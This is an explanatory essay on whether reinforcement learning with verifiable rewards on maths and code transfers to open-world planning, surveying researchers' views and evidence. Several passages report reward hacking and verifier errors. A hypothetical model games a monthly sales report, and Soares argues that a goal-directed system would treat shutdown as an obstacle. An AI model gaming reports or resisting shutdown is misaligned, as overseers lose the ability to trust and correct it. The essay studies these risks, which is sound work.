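# Does success on checkable mathematics and code transfer to planning in the open world?

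## Verifiers, training and open-world planning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model, which has already learned to predict the next piece of text, writes many attempts at each problem. A program called the verifier marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The verifier may compare answers with a key, run software tests or check formal proofs. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, where checking takes few resources and is fairly reliable.

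Developers used RLVR to build "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, in September 2024. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RLVR as the major new stage that developers had added to training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Much of the work people want AI to do cannot be checked against an answer key. Running a business or directing a research programme requires open-world planning, which means choosing actions by their predicted effects in a setting that is not fully specified, cannot be restarted and contains other agents. Researchers disagree about whether training on checkable problems produces this ability.

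The disagreement matters for safety because early writers on AI risk had open-world planning in mind. In the early 2010s, one proposal for safe AI was to build a tool or an oracle, a system that suggests plans or answers questions and leaves every action to people. Critics feared the system's search over consequences, regardless of who carried out the plan. To recommend a plan, the system would predict the effects of a great many candidates on the world, score the predicted outcomes and report the plan with the best score. The people who read the report are part of that world, so the search can find a plan that scores well because of how they will react to it. It can also find a plan too complicated for them to check.

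### How the training works

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). It describes training models on roughly 30,000 prompts drawn from school arithmetic, harder mathematics problems, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a far longer run. The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program scored the attempts by comparing final answers with the key in mathematics and by running the code against prepared tests in programming. A second reward, of equal weight, covered the layout of the response. Neither reward depended on whether the model's reasoning was sound.

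The training algorithm weights each of the 16 attempts relative to the group by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If 4 attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, its weight is about +3.9. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable, and it limits the size of each step. When all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

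DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's responses grew much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. Nobody had programmed in these habits, but DeepSeek's researchers note that the original training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

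In the form that Lambert and colleagues give it, the objective is:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* an attempt, and π<sub>θ</sub> the model with adjustable parameters θ. The verifier *v* gives a fixed reward for a correct attempt (10 in *Tülu 3*) and zero otherwise. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The formula has no term for what happens in the world after the verdict. A proof that passes the checker is rewarded whatever anyone later does with it, and in this respect the objective is very different from the search over consequences that the critics described.

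The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses nearly the same formula as RLVR but scores answers with a reward model instead of a verifier. The reward model is a second neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes the procedure. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model so that the gap between its scores for two answers matched the odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. The labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so the reward model learned from inconsistent judgments.

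A model in training can also exploit gaps in a learned scorer to get a high score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek's researchers didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of training R1, they used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps could lead to hacking. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, using very little compute, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises developers to make tasks verifiable wherever they can. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, the difficulty in RLHF is estimating what people want from noisy comparisons, while in RLVR it is finding successes that may be very rare.

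Verifiers can also be wrong, as when an answer key accepts a lucky guess or an incomplete set of tests passes broken code. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the conditions under which reward rises during training while correctness falls. They also showed that the data a developer sees during training are generally too limited to reveal the wrongly accepted answers. Finding those answers therefore also requires an outside audit of correctness.

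Commercial models combine several training signals. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) describes training separate specialists for scientific and mathematical reasoning, for coding and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. Such a model is poor evidence about RLVR alone, because outsiders cannot tell which part of the training produced a given ability.

### What makes a task verifiable

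The most quoted account of which tasks suit this training is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei. Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes many trials to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing whether it benefits the general population would take years.

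His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability has five conditions, which the table applies to a competition problem in mathematics and to an electric bicycle maker's plan to start selling in Brazil.

| Wei's condition | Competition problem | Plan to enter the Brazilian market |
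|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | One number is right | Owners may want profit, market share or low risk |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | A program compares two numbers | Sales figures arrive over several years |
| Scalable: many solutions can go through the check at once | Thousands of attempts in parallel | The company enters once |
| Low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution | Close, apart from lucky guesses | Exchange rates and rivals' decisions also move the result |
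| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by degree | Right or wrong only | Profit is a matter of degree |

The competition problem meets the first four conditions but not the last. Wei regards that as a small defect, since averaging right-or-wrong marks over many examples gives a graded score. The market plan misses the first four and meets the last, because profit gives a fine-grained ranking of outcomes. But profit can be measured only for plans that have been carried out, and the company will carry out just one, so it will never learn what the rejected plans would have earned. It also can't try again from the same position, which violates the requirement in Karpathy's list of conditions, quoted by Willison (2025), that the training environment be "resettable".

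How easily a task can be verified depends partly on work done beforehand. Wei notes that a competition problem is trivial to mark only for someone who already has the answer key, and that code is tedious to check by reading but quick to check with a good set of tests. The bicycle company could similarly pay for a simulated market, or write a list of criteria for another language model to apply as judge. Marking would then take seconds, but a pass would show only that the plan did well in the simulation or was rated well by the judge model. Finding out how closely those results match sales in Brazil would again take years.

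Even software has a milder form of this problem. *The Verification Horizon*, a study of rewards for coding agents, starts from the observation that users never fully specify what they want, so a test suite stands in for their intent, and training widens any gap between the two.

"Hard to verify" is also too coarse a label for the Brazilian plan. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the usual split between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on that essay expects that, among hard-to-verify tasks, AI will take over those that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest. The plan is expensive to check, but its aims are also disputed and its result is noisy, and spending more on checking would not settle what the owners want.

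Wei's law is a conjecture, and the word "proportional" is loose because the law has no scale for measuring verifiability. His main evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and nearly all the popular ones meet his first four conditions. But he also remarks that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The record therefore supports the claim that AI can be trained to do checkable tasks. It is much weaker evidence that uncheckable tasks are harder to train for, since few people built tests for them. The law also concerns only training on the task itself. A model might become good at planning a market entry without having trained on one, because of something it learned elsewhere.

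Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, takes up that possibility in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. She first corrects a common account of reasoning models, that they do well where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Having a definite answer is different from being easy to verify. The question of whether a certain reaction pathway yields a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem written to fixed constraints has no single correct version, but a reader can quickly see whether it meets them, so RLVR could make more use of the poem than of the chemistry question.

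She then asks where else, beyond mathematics and code, developers can grade answers to hard problems automatically, and how much gains in the graded areas will spill over into other tasks. Progress could continue if automatic grading extends to more areas or if spillover is strong. A good simulated market would allow automatic grading of answers to the bicycle company's problem, though it would hardly be needed if spillover were strong.

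Toner's own guess, from spring 2025, combines the two. She expected automatic grading to extend to some more areas, though these would be only a small share of what people want from AI. She also expected enough spillover that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples would be enough for many of the others. She left open how broad each set of examples could be. One set might cover "manage an online business", or developers might need separate sets for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting.

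### Subject, length and goal

Spillover can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often taken as evidence for another.

Skill transfer is improvement on tasks outside the training set, caused by training on other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* provides rough evidence about it, because the researchers tested the model between training stages. The first round of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning, raised the AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0 percent. On two tests of how well a model answers general requests, the AlpacaEval score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final round, which added reward models, raised them to 87.6 and 92.3. That looks like weak transfer from reasoning to general helpfulness. But the comparison is flawed because DeepSeek had collected the preference data for its helpfulness reward model using ArenaHard's prompt format,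 so the final round trained the model on something close to one of the tests. Neither test involves a plan that anyone will carry out.

Extension from short to long tasks differs from transfer between subjects because it can happen within a single subject. Researchers measure it by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99 times in 100 and never notices a mistake will finish a hundred-step task about 37 percent of the time. If it catches and repairs half of its mistakes, it will finish about 61 percent of the time. Toner includes noticing errors and backtracking among the general tactics that models seem to have learned from mathematics and code, and these tactics are one way practice on short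 problems could help with long ones.

The length of a task is different from the delay before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) mentions that the best models can move Bun, a large piece of software for running JavaScript, into another programming language in a week, after which an existing test suite can check the result. The same essay describes research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, as having extremely long feedback loops, since it may take years to find out whether an idea was any good. The Brazilian plan involves both long work and slow feedback. A model that can work for a week on software has shown that it can stay coherent through a long job, but not that it can judge what a distributor in São Paulo will do next year.

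Goal transfer means that a model carries an aim from training, such as getting a high score, into situations outside training. In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end, ignoring the coin on the way. Its ability to get through levels had generalized, but not its supposed goal of collecting coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure by the model's behaviour in the new setting, where it has the abilities that the intended goal requires but acts in a way that fits some other goal. "Goal" in this sense need not imply anything about an inner life.

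RLVR allows the same ambiguity. During training, a model that aims to solve the problem and one that aims to produce whatever the verifier accepts earn the same reward whenever the verifier is right, but the second earns more when the verifier is wrong. A developer cannot tell from the score alone which aim a model has acquired.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. A better world model makes the agent's plans more competent, but if the agent ranks outcomes by a flawed standard, it becomes better at pursuing the wrong ones.

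At the bicycle company, a model with skill transfer alone might answer a question about Brazilian import duties well but lose track of the project by the second month. A model that could also sustain the work might run the launch from start to finish in the owners' interest. If it had also carried over the aim of scoring well from training, and the owners judged the launch by a monthly sales report, it would have a reason to make the report look good whether or not that helped the launch.

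## The case that reasoning skill transfers broadly

The leading AI developers are spending billions of dollars on training environments in the hope that practice on checkable tasks will produce a general planner. As the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes their reasoning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), a model that has learned to complete millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of different environments should also pick up general problem-solving skills, including how to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. If this works fully, Patel writes, such a model could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his 1948 Senate race than Johnson could have given himself, and could have built SpaceX with $100 million in 2002. Patel doubts that the training will transfer this far, mainly because nobody can replay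 an election or a company thousands of times.

People who believe in the bet have answers to two common complaints about language models. Models need far more examples than a person does, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Models also don't learn on the job, because their parameters stay fixed while they work, but they can use whatever is in their context window, the text they can take into account at one time. If that window could hold six months of work, a model might not need to update its parameters at all.

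### What laboratory staff claim

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the bet in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared the current stage of reinforcement learning to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. Amodei expects similar generalization as reinforcement learning moves from competition mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. He said Anthropic builds training environments to get this breadth and doesn't try to cover every skill.

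He also said that scores on many kinds of tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. That is evidence that reinforcement learning works on the tasks developers include in training, which is a weaker claim than saying the gains transfer to tasks they leave out.

Amodei was less certain about work that nobody can easily verify. He gave a 90 percent chance that AI would reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Some of his remaining doubt concerned outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan. He admitted one fundamental uncertainty, about tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery comparable to the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel suggested that this emphasis on verification implied a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei replied that he already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify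 to things that don't". If he is wrong, he expects models to master the verifiable tasks and carry many of those skills over, but still fall short on some of the rest. He gave no measurements of this generalization. His position gives him access to evidence that outsiders lack and a commercial reason to be optimistic.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, called Deep Research an "existence proof" that reasoning models can succeed without easily verifiable rewards (Latent Space podcast interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, 2025). Deep Research searches the web and writes long reports, which can't be checked against an answer key. Brown argued that people can still tell a good report from a mediocre one. However, OpenAI trained the system on browsing as well as reasoning tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Deep Research's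 success therefore shows that reinforcement learning can help with work that lacks an exact verifier, but not that training on mathematics and code alone would have been enough.

### Habits that could carry over

Training on mathematics can help with planning a market launch only if the two tasks have something in common, most plausibly habits of work. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to break hard steps into simpler ones, recognize and correct its mistakes, and try a different approach when the current one was failing.

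**Breaking a problem into parts.** The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* points out that more things are verifiable than it first appears if one includes the components of a task. An electric bicycle company can't look up whether it should enter Brazil, but it can look up the import duty, the certification rules for batteries and the prices of competing bicycles. The parts affect each other, though, so a model could answer every question correctly and still combine the answers into a bad plan. For example, the retail price depends on the distributor's margin, which depends on expected sales, which depend on the retail price.

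**Noticing errors and backtracking.** OpenAI reports that Deep Research learned to backtrack and react to new information. Suppose a model is estimating Brazilian demand for electric bicycles and discovers that its main source also counted mopeds. It should abandon the estimate and look for customs data, much as it would abandon a proof that led to a contradiction.

A contradiction shows up as soon as the model derives it, whereas a distributor's unreliability may show only after the company has signed a contract. Brown made a similar point about robots, which can't undo breaking something but could have simulated the movement first and decided against it. Backtracking can therefore help a planner before it acts, provided the planner predicts the consequences well enough to foresee problems.

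A model's chain of thought serves as its working notes. Attempts are more likely to fail when the notes confuse the model, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) should favour notes that the model can use later. This would help with any long job. For example, a model managing a product launch in Brazil could record that a distributor refused exclusive terms, and why, and avoid making the same offer three months later.

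Amodei argued that software shows how much a model can learn from written records. A model can read a company's code into its context window and take in what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Patel questioned how many other jobs have a record like a codebase to serve as memory. Without one, the model would have to write the record itself, which requires judging what will matter later. Neither offered evidence about how well models do this outside software.

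Competition mathematics gives little practice at gathering information before acting, because the question normally contains everything needed to answer it. Programming gives more, since a model often has to read existing files before it can safely change them. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model would study the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read reactions online, ask Patel and his staff questions, and then do the job.

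His hunch, which he gave roughly even odds, was that this was one to three years away. He said it depended on models becoming more reliable at using ordinary computer programs. A model might know that it should look through the old edits but be unable to operate the editing software. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in fifteen months.

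### Why a few habits might be enough

These habits may be enough to turn a system that is good at mathematics into one that can run a business, because the system already knows about much more than mathematics when reinforcement learning begins. Its pretraining text includes company histories, accounts of negotiations, trade rules and memoirs. Learning to predict that text requires learning something about how customers, officials and business partners behave. The model may already know a lot of what a planner needs, and mainly lack a reliable way of using it.

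The essay *o1: a technical primer* condenses this idea into the formula "Agency = Prediction + Decision". It compares o1 with AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines perfect prediction with perfect decision-making. In o1, on this account, the language model does the predicting, and reinforcement learning adds a search through possible courses of action. The essay presents the comparison as speculation, but standard decision theory makes the division of labour clear. A planner chooses the action

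$$a^*=\arg\max_a \sum_s p(s\mid a,c)\,U(s)$$

where *c* is the current situation, *s* a possible outcome, *p* the probability of that outcome if the planner takes action *a*, and *U* the value of the outcome. Pretraining would provide the estimates of *p*. The habits learned through RLVR would help the model propose actions, work through their effects and discard the bad ones. The user's instructions would indicate *U*, at least roughly.

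For example, suppose the model estimates that a launch through a distributor has a 60 percent chance of earning $2 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $1 million, for an expected profit of $0.8 million. It estimates that a chain of company-owned shops has a 30 percent chance of earning $5 million and a 70 percent chance of losing $2 million, for an expected profit of $0.1 million. The model recommends the distributor. But if the distributor's real chance of success is only 30 percent, that plan has an expected loss of $0.1 million and the shops are the better choice. The model's advice would then be bad even though its arithmetic was correct. More careful reasoning would help only if it led the model to recheck the 60 percent estimate or look for better evidence.

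If RLVR mostly teaches models to use their existing knowledge, it should do little for models with little knowledge. Brown thinks reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, and compares the attempt to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a set of course notes, reports that this kind of training became viable only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

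The same dependence could limit how far transfer goes. The essay *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* argues that pretraining sets a limit that models struggle to exceed. Models have improved steadily at proofs and code but have lagged in writing and long-term research taste. The essay attributes this lag to how much control a model has over its own exploration before it receives feedback. Anyone who expects broad transfer needs to explain why models lag in writing even though the pretraining text contains a vast amount of good writing.

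### Variety, length and the cost of crossing over

In a 2025 online exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued that models had probably been getting better at many kinds of long tasks for several years. He expected this to continue as developers added more training environments, because training in a wide variety of them should teach general agency skills. The sceptic he was debating also expected some transfer, but thought that each increase in task length would require steeply more computing power.

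The reasoning behind Kokotajlo's view is that a greater variety of training environments favours general habits over tricks that work in only a few. If training is split equally among 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 0.1 percent of attempts. Checking one's work can earn reward in nearly all of the environments, so training reinforces it far more often.

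It also favours any habit that depends on what the environments share. Nearly all of them set a predefined task, give the model the means to complete it and end with a score. A model could learn from all 1,000 environments that every problem has a solution within reach, or that a failed attempt has no consequences, and neither assumption would help it in Brazil.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could replace very good software engineers at a leading AI company was 2028, with perhaps a 30 percent chance that it would happen in the 2030s. Even if this forecast comes true, it won't settle whether skills transfer to open-world planning, because much of software engineering is checkable.

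Developers also need skill at short tasks to extend to long ones. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), a Stanford lecture, Brown notes that o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The OpenAI model that achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and systems built around current models run for days or weeks. These figures are running times, not time horizons. Brown also acknowledges that the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month. In the Latent Space interview, he called such delays the strongest argument for expecting slow progress, particularly in fields like drug discovery. Developers can't collect millions of month-long attempts, so they are counting on much of the skill to come from shorter tasks.

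Jacob Pfau, an AI alignment researcher, has estimated how much more data a model needs if it trains on a verifiable task to improve at a similar task without a verifier. His best guess is that reaching a given level of performance takes between 3 and 10 times as many examples as training directly on the unverifiable task. He had in mind training on olympiad problems to improve at tasks such as comparing the clarity of two proofs. If 1,000 graded comparisons would bring a model to the desired level, about 3,000 to 10,000 olympiad problems should do so too.

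That could save money. If an expert charges $50 to grade a comparison and a machine-checked problem costs 50 cents, the direct route costs $50,000, while even the expensive end of Pfau's range costs $5,000. But his figure is a guess about neighbouring tasks, since comparing proofs is still mathematics, and nobody could use it to calculate how many olympiad problems it takes to learn to judge a Brazilian distributor. He also says that the multiplier won't be constant, because returns diminish, and accepts that some areas need training of their own.

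### Competence and goals

If developers are right that skill at mathematics and code transfers to open-world planning, their models may become more goal-directed as well as more capable. Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that these are nearly the same property. Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risk, reasons that long tasks in the real world run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely finish, so one that succeeds must find a way around each obstacle and return to its original target. Soares describes such a system as "wanting" the outcome "in the behaviorist sense", and makes no claim about feelings or about what goes on inside it.

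Soares adds that the goal such a system pursues may not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warmth and admiration, and later invented birth control. Soares concedes that he offers even less argument for this claim than for his first. The claim is a version of goal transfer, applied to systems that are good at getting past obstacles. Soares warns that an attempt by developers to shut down such a system would be another obstacle for it to get past.

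Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a system can be very good at working out which action would maximize some quantity without wanting that quantity. If the user asks about a different quantity, the system applies the same skill to that one. The user therefore controls the target through the prompt, while arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control what an AI wants. Another commenter gave the example of a chess program, which plans superbly but does nothing to stop someone from turning over the board.

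One participant replied with an earlier argument by Soares that the real world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. An experimenter, for example, would have to plan for every possible result. But the user could ask the model again after each result, as the bicycle company might ask every Monday what to do next. Seen from outside, the company and the model together would pursue the launch persistently, and the owners could still change the question the following week. They would have fewer chances to do so with a system that ran for months without being asked. Soares's argument is therefore most persuasive for the long, unsupervised work that the laboratories hope to automate, though it does not settle who sets the goal.

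Another commenter asked for predictions that would distinguish Soares's theory from its rivals, and offered one. He gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookstore. He expected AI to manage long tasks like writing a novel without general goal-directedness. Others replied that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system was acting as a tool or as an agent.

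### What the view predicts

The claim that skill transfers broadly is easier to test than the claim about wanting. It implies several predictions that could turn out false.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training only on mathematics and code improves performance on unrelated tasks that have no verifier | Improvement stops at tasks that resemble the training problems |
| For the same total amount of training, more varied environments lead to better results on unfamiliar tasks | Variety helps only when it brings in the tested task or a close relative |
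| Practice on tasks that take hours improves performance on tasks that take weeks | Each increase in length requires a large amount of training at that length |
| Crossing to a similar task without a verifier takes about 3 to 10 times as many examples | The crossing takes hundreds of times as many, or performance levels off early |
| Results on open-ended work follow results on checkable work after a delay | The gap keeps widening as training grows |

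Commercial models provide only limited evidence on most of these points, because developers rarely disclose every environment they use for training. For instance, Claude's progress at playing Pokémon looks like transfer, since a notice on the public stream of its games states that it has never trained on any Pokémon game, but viewers can't tell whether it trained on other video games. The problem gets worse as laboratories add environments, because fewer tasks remain clearly outside the training set.

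## The case that skill stays near the verifier

Sceptics of broad transfer accept that RLVR makes models much better at the tasks developers train them on. Most accept some spillover to other tasks, but they doubt that it extends as far as running a company. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, who heads the training-environment business at the data company Scale AI, as saying that some generalization happens "but there are fundamental limitations". Rane sees what leading developers order, though his employer earns more if every skill needs its own environment. Kantrowitz expects developers' models to diverge, with one good at accounting and another at booking concert tickets, which would be odd if training on either task taught both.

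### Tasks that nobody can rerun

It is easy to verify whether a model has operated an ordinary program or website correctly. An order on Etsy, for example, either went through or didn't. Yet models have improved at computer use much more slowly than at coding, Patel writes in his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting state. This is what Karpathy meant by a resettable environment.

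For a coding task, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. The developer can build an imitation of the site instead, but this takes a lot of work. Kantrowitz reports that an imitation banking site has to allow for almost every step a user might take.

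Computer use is not a clean test of Patel's claim, because he mentions two other possible causes of the slow progress. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about as much of the context window as a million tokens (word fragments). He also expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can write the imitation sites itself, and the scores Amodei cited were already rising fast.

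A business, a court case or an election is a harder problem, because nobody can build a faithful copy of one. Each attempt has to happen in the real world, the result may take years, and the developer can't go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered. RLVR depends on comparing attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek's algorithm, for example, judged each attempt against 15 others at the same question. A lawyer who calls a surprise witness and wins has no other attempts at the same trial to compare with, and even a retrial would differ because the other side would now expect the witness.

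A developer could instead compare many different trials. Suppose calling a surprise witness raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. The developer would need about 1,600 trials with the tactic and 1,600 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. A resettable simulator could run that many attempts in an afternoon, but in court the law and the habits of opposing lawyers might change before the data were complete.

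Patel finds a further hint against transfer in Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. He asks how skill will transfer from office exercises to founding a company if it doesn't transfer from short tasks to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about how much text a model handles, which is related to task length but not the same.

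### One skill at a time

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also cites developers' own spending as evidence. They pay for environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this makes sense only if models won't soon learn on the job, because a model that could learn as people do wouldn't need to rehearse every program it might ever use before starting work.

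Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply misses why the biologist is useful. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so the model would need more training to work in another laboratory. A worker makes many such small judgments every day, and they change from day to day.

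Developers might still prefer to teach common skills once, because that costs less than having each copy of a model learn them. Patel accepts this for browsers and other standard tools but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. His inference from spending is weaker than his point about the laboratory, because a developer that expected a general learner in three years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now.

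Few sceptics have quantified how little skill spills over. In the discussion of *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, its author guessed that spillover to tasks without a verifier was below 10 percent, where 100 percent would mean that they improved proportionally as much as verified tasks. On that guess, training that closed 40 percent of the gap to a perfect score on verified tasks would close less than 4 percent of the gap on the others. The author had found no established measure of spillover, and outsiders couldn't calculate one without a list of the training tasks.

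The sceptic's guess is closer to the optimists' numbers than it looks. Pfau estimates that crossing to a neighbouring task takes 3 to 10 times as many examples. If gains were proportional to the number of examples, that would imply spillover of 10 to 33 percent, and the two estimates would meet at 10 percent. But Pfau's figure was for closely related tasks, and the sceptic meant unverified tasks in general.

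### Gains of fixed size

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, predicted that language models would become useful tools but not autonomous general intelligence. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in fixed environments but leave them failing badly outside them. Longer reasoning, or AI judges where no verifier exists, might help in other fields, but Ruthenis calls this a "fixed-size improvement". It would raise performance once, whereas a self-improving system would build each gain on the last.

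He thinks a model is competent only at problems whose solutions appeared in training and at a small range of problems close to each one. It can therefore be excellent at one task and hopeless at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do the second. For him, real agency means keeping to a goal even when the task becomes too complicated to describe with patterns learned beforehand.

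In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis applied this to long tasks. He would have expected reasoning models to learn a compact method to reason productively for as long as necessary. Instead, each model seemed to have a limit, and developers raised it by training a larger model. He expected agents to be "fixed-horizon" in the same way, and each extension to need steeply more computing power. For example, if each doubling of the task length a model could manage took three times the training, going from one hour to about six months of full-time work would take ten doublings and roughly 59,000 times the training.

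A fixed gain can still be very large. One commenter on *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* described a 20-step task in which a model gets each step right half the time, so it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99 percent, it completes the task 82 percent of the time. Another commenter replied that such gains still have a limit. At 99 percent per step, the same model would finish a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time.

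Both calculations assume that a model never repairs a mistake, and recent evidence from software counts against Ruthenis on this point. In early 2026, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research estimated how long a software task publicly available models could complete half the time, if the task was easy to check and needed few new ideas. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts this length between a month and several years of human work. The models write a set of tests and then keep changing the program until it passes, so an early mistake rarely ruins the project. If a model recovers from errors well enough, there is no fixed limit on the length of task it can complete.

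The estimate is one researcher's tentative judgment. He bases it partly on his own trials, including some on tasks he doesn't identify, and partly on other people's results, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He thinks the horizon is far shorter at 90 percent reliability. But he was not the only one surprised by how fast software progressed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster now at METR, an organization that measures time horizons, says her predictions of 14 January 2026 looked much too conservative a month later. *A Bear Case* had claimed that software agents break down once a codebase becomes complex enough.

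The same post supports the other half of Ruthenis's case. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon on these easily checked tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's software tasks, though its researcher had expected a factor of 4. He also finds that models have poor taste and judgment in many fields, that these improve more slowly than general agentic skill, and that they don't carry over well from one field to another. The largest drop in performance is between tasks a model can check while working and tasks that only the developer can check during training. Whether the developer can check the task at all seems to matter less. A verifier therefore appears to help a model most when the model can use it while working, and the electric bicycle company in Brazil won't have one.

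Ruthenis wrote that he would have nagging doubts about his forecast until the matter was settled. He expected that longer reasoning would not "solve" mathematics, but said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail too.

### Knowledge that exists in one place

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is also pessimistic, but he thinks the obstacle is knowledge specific to a project rather than the length of the task. Building a company or a new system produces a mass of interconnected knowledge about who is who, which constraints apply and why people made earlier decisions. None of this is on the internet, so it isn't in the training data. He expects models to struggle more when a task requires more of it.

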